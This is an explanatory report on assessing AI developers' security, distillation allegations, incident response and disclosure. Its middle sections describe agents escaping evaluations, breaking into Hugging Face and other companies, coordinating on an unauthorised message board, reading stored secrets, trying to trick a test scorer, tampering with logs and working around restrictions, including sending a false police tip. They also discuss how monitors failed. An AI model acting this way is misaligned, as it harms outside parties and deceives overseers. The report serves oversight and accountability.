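Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by its competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that this probably broke Anthropic's policy, which promised protection from corporate espionage teams. Habryka's reason was that a senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.

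Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. On this reading, a cloud provider's staff can be "insiders". Habryka thought this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had taken the policy to mean 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. He had understood "insiders" to mean people with that access, and said he was not sure why the policy referred to access to the systems instead.

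Nobody in this exchange thought such a theft was likely. Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year at about 6%. It is more useful to know that a senior employee and an attentive reader could disagree so widely about whom the promise excluded. An assessor can avoid this problem by asking how many people, at the developer and at each partner, can access a machine that holds the weights.

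### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so the copier doesn't need the original model's weights. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

To copy a model by distillation, a copier needs a model of its own, the computing power to train it, and the ability to query the original. Limiting access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, therefore protects well against distillation but much less against theft.

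On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The main targets were coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and said the accounts broke its terms of service.

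Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details are specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic described its records without publishing them and did not state in its post when each campaign began.

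OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation but gave no details.

In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. The agencies said the six companies had been extracting material from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Anthropic published new allegations the same month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, about nine times the February total.

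China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The technique is ordinary, as the ministry says and both Anthropic and the agencies accept, but that does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. A customer should ask each accused company whether it trained a given model on Claude's or GPT's answers, and whether it will put its reply in the contract.

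### How much comes across

Anthropic says distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. U.S. agencies call it the core of the accused Chinese companies' strategy. No public measurement supports either claim, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. A good test would train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

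Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate of how much copying helps Chinese companies. In its February post, it argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on copying, and uses this to defend American controls on chip exports. Copying hasn't let every company catch up, since CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. Distillation probably saves these companies a good deal of work on particular skills, but the public evidence isn't enough to estimate how much.

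Anthropic's claim that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is also an assertion, but it is plausible. Filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the model's answers, so distillation cannot copy them. It could copy refusals if the copier collected them, but someone who wants a better coding model has little reason to do so.

A developer that distills another's model can add safeguards that reflect its own priorities. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. An assessor should therefore test a distilled model's safeguards directly rather than infer them from the original's.

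The allegations are also evidence about Anthropic's own controls. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from its lower security standard, saying the models concerned were not yet dangerous. Sixteen months later it reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It has since described better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and work to make its answers less useful to copiers. To judge whether these measures work, an assessor needs to know how many exchanges a typical campaign completes before Anthropic stops it.

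### What outsiders can check

Developers have good reason to keep some security details secret, because a full description of their defences would help a thief. Habryka accepted this when Clinton declined to go into detail. But developers sometimes use this argument to withhold more than it justifies. Stating which attackers a system should stop, or how many people have access, reveals little about how the defences work.

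Secrecy can also reduce checking inside a company. Before July 2026, Anthropic had to show its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since then, it has had to show them to at least 200 employees. This makes a leak less likely, but fewer people can notice if a public version omits something important.

| What to find out | Public evidence | What an audit would add |
|---|---|---|
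| Whom the security should stop | The framework, including its footnotes and older versions | Whether testers playing that attacker succeeded |
| Who can reach the weights | Sometimes a description of the approval process | The number of people, at the company and its partners |
| Whether the controls work | Certificates and the company's own figures | Exceptions to the controls, and flaws that testers found but nobody has fixed |
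| Whether anyone has stolen a model | Known leaks | Access logs, and how far back they go |
| Whether anyone has distilled a model | The developer's allegations | The account records, and the time from first use to ban |

Anthropic's certificates are some evidence of good security, since several required outside audits, but they cover general security management and don't establish that a particular attacker would fail. Staffing figures are similarly limited evidence. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security or related work and reported 5.2%, which only just met its own standard. An outsider can't tell how many of those people work on protecting the weights.

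The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a developer's models are secure. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and that the public never hears about many of them. An insurer should therefore give little weight to a developer's statement that it knows of no theft, unless the developer can also show that it would have noticed one.

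## Judging how a developer responds to an incident

On 19 July 2026, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's own models, eight days after those models had broken into Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, contained it and published a notice. That makes OpenAI look slow. But OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after the alert and the public the day after that, which looks fast. Both impressions are accurate, so an assessor should choose what to measure before reading a developer's own account:

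1. **Time to detect.** Count from the first harmful act until someone at the developer understands what happened. An alert that staff misread doesn't stop the clock.
2. **Time to stop.** Count until the last copy of the model has stopped, not the first.
3. **Time to tell those harmed.**
4. **Time to tell the public.**
5. **Completeness.** Check whether outsiders can work out the first four measures from the account, and whether later evidence contradicted it.
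6. **What changed.** Compare the new controls with the failure that actually occurred.

Each interval can start when the harm began, which shows how long other people were exposed, or when the developer found out, which shows how candid the developer was. A developer with poor monitoring can do very well on the second measure, because it can't delay reporting something it hasn't noticed.

Counting incidents is a poor substitute for these measures, since a developer that searches its records will find more incidents. A developer may have no known cases because it hasn't looked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

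### The legal deadlines

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident generally run from its discovery, so a developer can meet them by promptly reporting what it knows, even if it was slow to detect the incident. The last column shows when a report would have been due if 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion, counts as the date of discovery.

| Place | Rule | Deadline for the first report | Due date in the OpenAI case, if the rule applied |
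|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 23 July |
| European Union | AI Act ("without undue delay"), with set periods in the code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 25 July |
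| China | National rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | For incidents above a set severity, 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure and 4 hours for most other network operators | 20 July |

These rules all require developers to notify a government. They set no deadline for telling the public, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. Other laws may require developers to notify people whose personal data has leaked.

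How the rules define an incident matters as much as their deadlines. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That category excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it. China's rules concern cybersecurity in general, so they could cover a break-in by an AI agent but not a chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice.

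### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which also supplies most of these dates:

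| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | First alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Second alert, after an outage; responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume after repairs |
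| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Third alert; OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

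The technical report gives times as well as dates for the main events. The models first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which gives these intervals:

| Step | After the intrusion began | After the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 days 7 hours | – |
| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation | 8 days 13 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
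| OpenAI tells the public | 10 days | 2 days |
| Technical report | 46 days | 38 days |

### Three warnings

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and the alert of 5 July came six days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI mostly did not miss them. On 27 June its monitoring worked and its staff correctly traced the activity to the evaluation, but they let the evaluation continue.

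On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a security fault. They took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw a day later. They handled the fault they could see competently, but didn't address why the models had exploited it. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although another team had noticed it in May.

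If a customer had asked OpenAI in June whether it monitored its evaluations, OpenAI could truthfully have said yes. More useful questions would have been who could stop an evaluation, on what evidence, and when someone last did so. All three alerts came on a weekend, and the intrusion also began on a weekend. No public evidence shows that weekend staffing affected OpenAI's decisions, but an assessor should ask about it too.

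The delay on 19 July also mattered because, while responders were investigating, the models read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another copy running. Fully stopping the models therefore took about ten days, although a reader of the timeline might have estimated a few hours. A developer should be able to list every place where a model is running before it needs to switch the model off.

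### Did OpenAI meet the deadlines?

OpenAI publicly announced the incident before three of the four dates in the table of deadlines. But an announcement is not a report to a regulator, and OpenAI (2026) did not mention making such a report.

The European five-day reporting period fits the incident best, since it covers cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed the code of practice. The period starts when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which for the attack on Hugging Face was 20 July. If the administrator-level compromise on 5 July was already a serious incident, a report was due on 10 July, a day before the intrusion. However, the code applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover the prototype, which was an internal model.

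California's reporting deadline may not have applied either, since nobody was hurt. A regulator could argue that the models' behavior fell under the category for deception, because they tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the models were trying to fool a test's scorer, not safety monitoring. A developer whose models break into another company can therefore still plausibly argue that it didn't have to report the incident to the state.

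### How the account changed

In its first post, OpenAI accepted responsibility, named GPT-5.6 Sol and promised a technical report. It also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post left out the two earlier alerts and Hugging Face's help in connecting the activity to the attack. OpenAI had found some Hugging Face credentials among the models' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack.

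Outsiders quickly asked for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that John Schulman, chief scientist at the rival developer Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, posted 13 points he wanted addressed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for more openness about how developers use AI internally. At that point neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

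OpenAI answered some of this in an update on 28 July. Fortune (2026) counted seven bullet points in the update and 23 pages in Hugging Face's report. OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used other people's accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It said it was notifying the services' owners.

The technical report was far more complete, and much of it was embarrassing to OpenAI. It disclosed earlier alerts and the decision to continue on 27 June, but gave no reasons for that decision, the one an assessor would most want to understand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the models. In its summary of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals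 "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report used the milder "could have".

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

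It also corrected OpenAI's initial public explanation that the models were looking for test answers. The reviewers found that the models could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting them. They had also researched ways to alter the records of what they had done. A developer could respond to the first explanation by hiding the answers better, but the reviewers' findings call for checks that still work when a model is trying to deceive the developer.

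The review's terms limit what it can tell an assessor about OpenAI's response:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates. The review excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the later attack on its internal systems.
- **Control of the text.** OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The reviewers reported that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
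- **Money.** METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.
- **Method.** The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers, and that this worry had affected its judgments about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. This candour is a good reason to trust what the review covers. But the review did not cover whether OpenAI should have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, so it cannot be cited as outside endorsement of OpenAI's response. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike acted as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers, and companies can often keep such work confidential.

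### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have called the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on that incident.

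On 27 June staff saw the alert and let the run continue, so better monitoring would not have fixed that failure. The new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is more relevant, because it makes a pause the default. Staff had established that the alert was real, so the rule would have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert at that level. In August the company was still deciding which behaviours belonged at each severity level. It also promised to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. By then it had paused some training and used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems.

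An assessor should ask for the log of severe alerts since August, with the time from each alert to a pause and the reason for every decision to continue.

### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face was the victim, but it also had users to protect, so its response is a useful comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days after the intrusion began and no more than a few days after the company detected it. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. In the notice, it told users to replace their access credentials and stated what it did not yet know, including which model was behind the attack and whether the attacker had reached customer data.

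The company used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it thought would normally take days. It also changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's longer report in late July added findings about customer content, and the company then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role outside parties played, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An assessor shouldn't mark a company down for corrections like these. An early, openly incomplete notice is more useful to the people at risk than a perfect one a month later, provided the company keeps updating it.

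### Claude's actions on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the companies had not noticed.

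Anthropic then built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test or gaining unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent evaluations of unreleased models.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

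The best-known case happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam.

*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, compared with nine days between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's call. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". An assessor should ask Anthropic when it first found the tip. If it found the tip in October, the problem was detection, but if it found it in August,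 it knew for weeks that the police had false information about a murder and didn't tell them.

The July review may have missed the tip because it was designed to find something else. It covered unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. The classifier looks for escapes and unexpected access, but this task required Claude to use live websites. Developers often search for a repeat of the last incident, so an assessor should ask what a review left out as well as what it found.

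Probably none of the deadlines in the table applied to the false tip, because it caused no severe harm. A large customer can set its own deadline, for example by requiring notice within five days of any unauthorised action on its systems, however minor.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting cases that nobody would otherwise have traced to it. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Assessors judging candour should give the most weight to disclosures that nobody could have forced.

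### xAI and Alibaba

xAI's Grok chatbot shows how to judge a promise made after an incident. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI explained a day later that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish those instructions, review changes to them and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

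Less than eight weeks later, another change led Grok to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler. xAI made the change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, by its own timeline. It apologised on 12 July and published some of the faulty instructions. xAI explained both incidents promptly and in fair detail. But it had promised constant monitoring after the first, and it still took 16 hours to stop the bot, even though the posts were public and users were complaining about them. The second incident is the best available evidence of whether xAI kept that promise, and it strongly suggests that it did not.

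An Alibaba-linked research team disclosed an incident much less visibly, in a technical paper posted at the end of 2025. *Let It Flow* describes an agent called ROME that began mining cryptocurrency on the team's machines during training. The cloud provider's firewall flagged the activity. The team first mistook it for an ordinary security fault, as OpenAI did on 5 July 2026, and recognised the agent's role only after comparing the firewall's records with its own training logs.

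The paper described the behaviour candidly and was useful to other researchers, but it gave no date for the incident, so an assessor can't calculate any of the intervals. Someone looking only for press releases or incident notices would have missed the disclosure. Searching technical papers is worthwhile, especially for Chinese developers.

### Why competition affects disclosure

An honest account can help competitors. OpenAI revealed in its first post that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning and removed some figures. Disclosure can also bring legal scrutiny. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states asked it to preserve documents, and a federal inquiry followed.

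A developer's silence about an incident can be worse for everyone else, because other developers use similar methods and can have the same fault without knowing it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic and Meta might have gone on running the same kind of test, and two of the three companies that Claude entered might never have learned of the break-ins.

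Most of the details that help other developers fix a fault don't help them compete, so disclosing an incident conflicts less with a developer's commercial interests than it may seem. Other developers need to know which control failed, what the early signs looked like and which outside software had a flaw, but they don't need the model's scores or raw reasoning. OpenAI revealed very little about its models when it told the maker of the flawed software about one vulnerability on 6 July, before the intrusion.

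Developers can also warn each other privately. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement left out xAI and all the Chinese developers. Private sharing can be faster than a public report, but customers and victims don't see it. An assessor should ask a member when it told the others about a given incident, and should ask OpenAI in particular whether it warned them between 27 June and 21 July.

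METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. If every developer had to follow the same rule, being candid would be less of a competitive disadvantage, because no company would look uniquely unsafe for reporting what its rivals also had to report.

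### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI publicly gave its account a week later.

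According to Chan (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

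The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

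The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer has to protect details that would help an attacker, and a researcher can break a sensible rule for a good reason. But OpenAI's explanation is too general for outsiders to check, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Outsiders could judge better if they saw the policy, the messages to METR and any earlier case in which OpenAI disciplined someone for a similar breach. METR could also say whether it received anything it shouldn't have.

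The effect of the dismissals on other staff may matter more than whether the dismissals were justified. In May, an OpenAI team saw signs of the problem, but the leaders handling the July response didn't know about them. A company in this position needs employees to raise concerns outside their own team, and they may be less willing to do so after seeing colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an investigator. California's law protects certain safety staff who report concerns about catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

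OpenAI can reduce the doubt by telling its staff in writing what they may share with an outside reviewer, whom to ask for approval to share anything else, and how quickly that person must answer. An assessor should ask for that document and ask METR privately whether OpenAI's employees have become more guarded since October.

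## Checking a developer's claims from outside

METR's reviewers spent six days inside OpenAI before they could correct the company's explanation of why its models broke into Hugging Face. Most assessors will never get such access, so they depend on other people's checks, such as published ratings, legally required disclosures, government investigations and audits. The usefulness of each check depends mainly on what the checker could see and whether the developer controlled what was published.

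### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition appeared in July 2026. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

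Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human ability), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

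| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The institute rounds down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. (The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 rounds down to the C in its table.) A customer who refused to buy from any company with an F would reject xAI and accept Alibaba, though their scores differ by only 0.22 points.

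The index measures disclosure at least as much as safety. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. Companies publish too little about how they protect their model weights for the index to assess it, so a developer with excellent security could get the same grade as one with poor security.

Leaving out the information-sharing domain wouldn't solve the problem. Recalculating the scores from the other five domain grades swaps only Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart. The other domains also depend on disclosure. In governance, Z.ai got an F although there were no reports of it retaliating against a whistleblower, while Alibaba got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault.

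The current harms domain comes closest to measuring results, because it uses benchmark tests and documented incidents. But the benchmarks cover fairly ordinary behaviour, and the experts warned that a model can score well and still seriously harm users.

The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of the index. Using evidence up to 3 June, the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and the intrusion began 38 days later. Nobody could have predicted the intrusion from the grade, but the institute's written comments were more useful. The institute had noted that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier.

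The appendix also contains facts that an assessor would otherwise have to search system cards for. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the version of its flagship model that had gone through the final safety tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests, but described the changes.

The three Chinese companies did badly, but so did xAI and Mistral, so the index doesn't simply penalise companies for being Chinese. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The institute admits that nobody knows whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow a government's draft standards.

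The summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for frameworks they had not published, partly because they have safety teams, but the institute criticised them for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, which it called "complete passivity". Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so their low grades partly reflect missing information. Z.ai's grades are also out of date because it has delayed a release over hacking risk and helped write a framework since June.

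The institute has its own positions on the issues it grades companies on. It argues in its report that companies should keep their promises to pause even if rivals don't. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If every indicator within a domain had equal weight, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score, too little to explain the ranking.

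The institute's outlook probably affects how harshly it grades companies more than how it ranks them. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. An insurer who cares mostly about data leaks can reasonably skip that domain and read the evidence on the others.

### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 came first and influenced the other two. Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

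| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra safety duties normally apply above 10^25 operations |
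| What the public sees | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The revenue threshold matters most for open-weight developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish model reports and report serious incidents to the state, but only large ones must register and publish a framework. A company that gives its weights away could train a very capable model and still earn too little to count as large.

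All three states require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. A developer can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by reporting that none took part.

The European code is more demanding about methods. Companies that sign it promise that their evaluations will be at least state of the art, include open-ended testing and give results that others could reproduce. But the full documents go to the EU's AI Office, so customers in Europe may see less than the regulator does.

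The American fines are small for companies of this size. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, which is 30,000 times a $1 million fine. But a regulator could find many violations, and a public finding would also reduce trust in the developer somewhat. The European fine is a more serious threat, since 3% of a $10 billion turnover is $300 million.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

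### Enforcement so far

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a document it promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for Astra. OpenAI did publish alignment tests in Astra's system card, so the dispute may depend on whether those tests count as a risk assessment. Only the attorney general can bring a case over a missing document.

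In August, California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and in late September it served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). No penalty was publicly known by early December.

The law may not cover the conduct in question. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion, and that State Senator Scott Wiener considers this a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the intrusion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

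The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include misleading customers about safeguards. The agency began an inquiry into AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

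The FTC's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This combination would let investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

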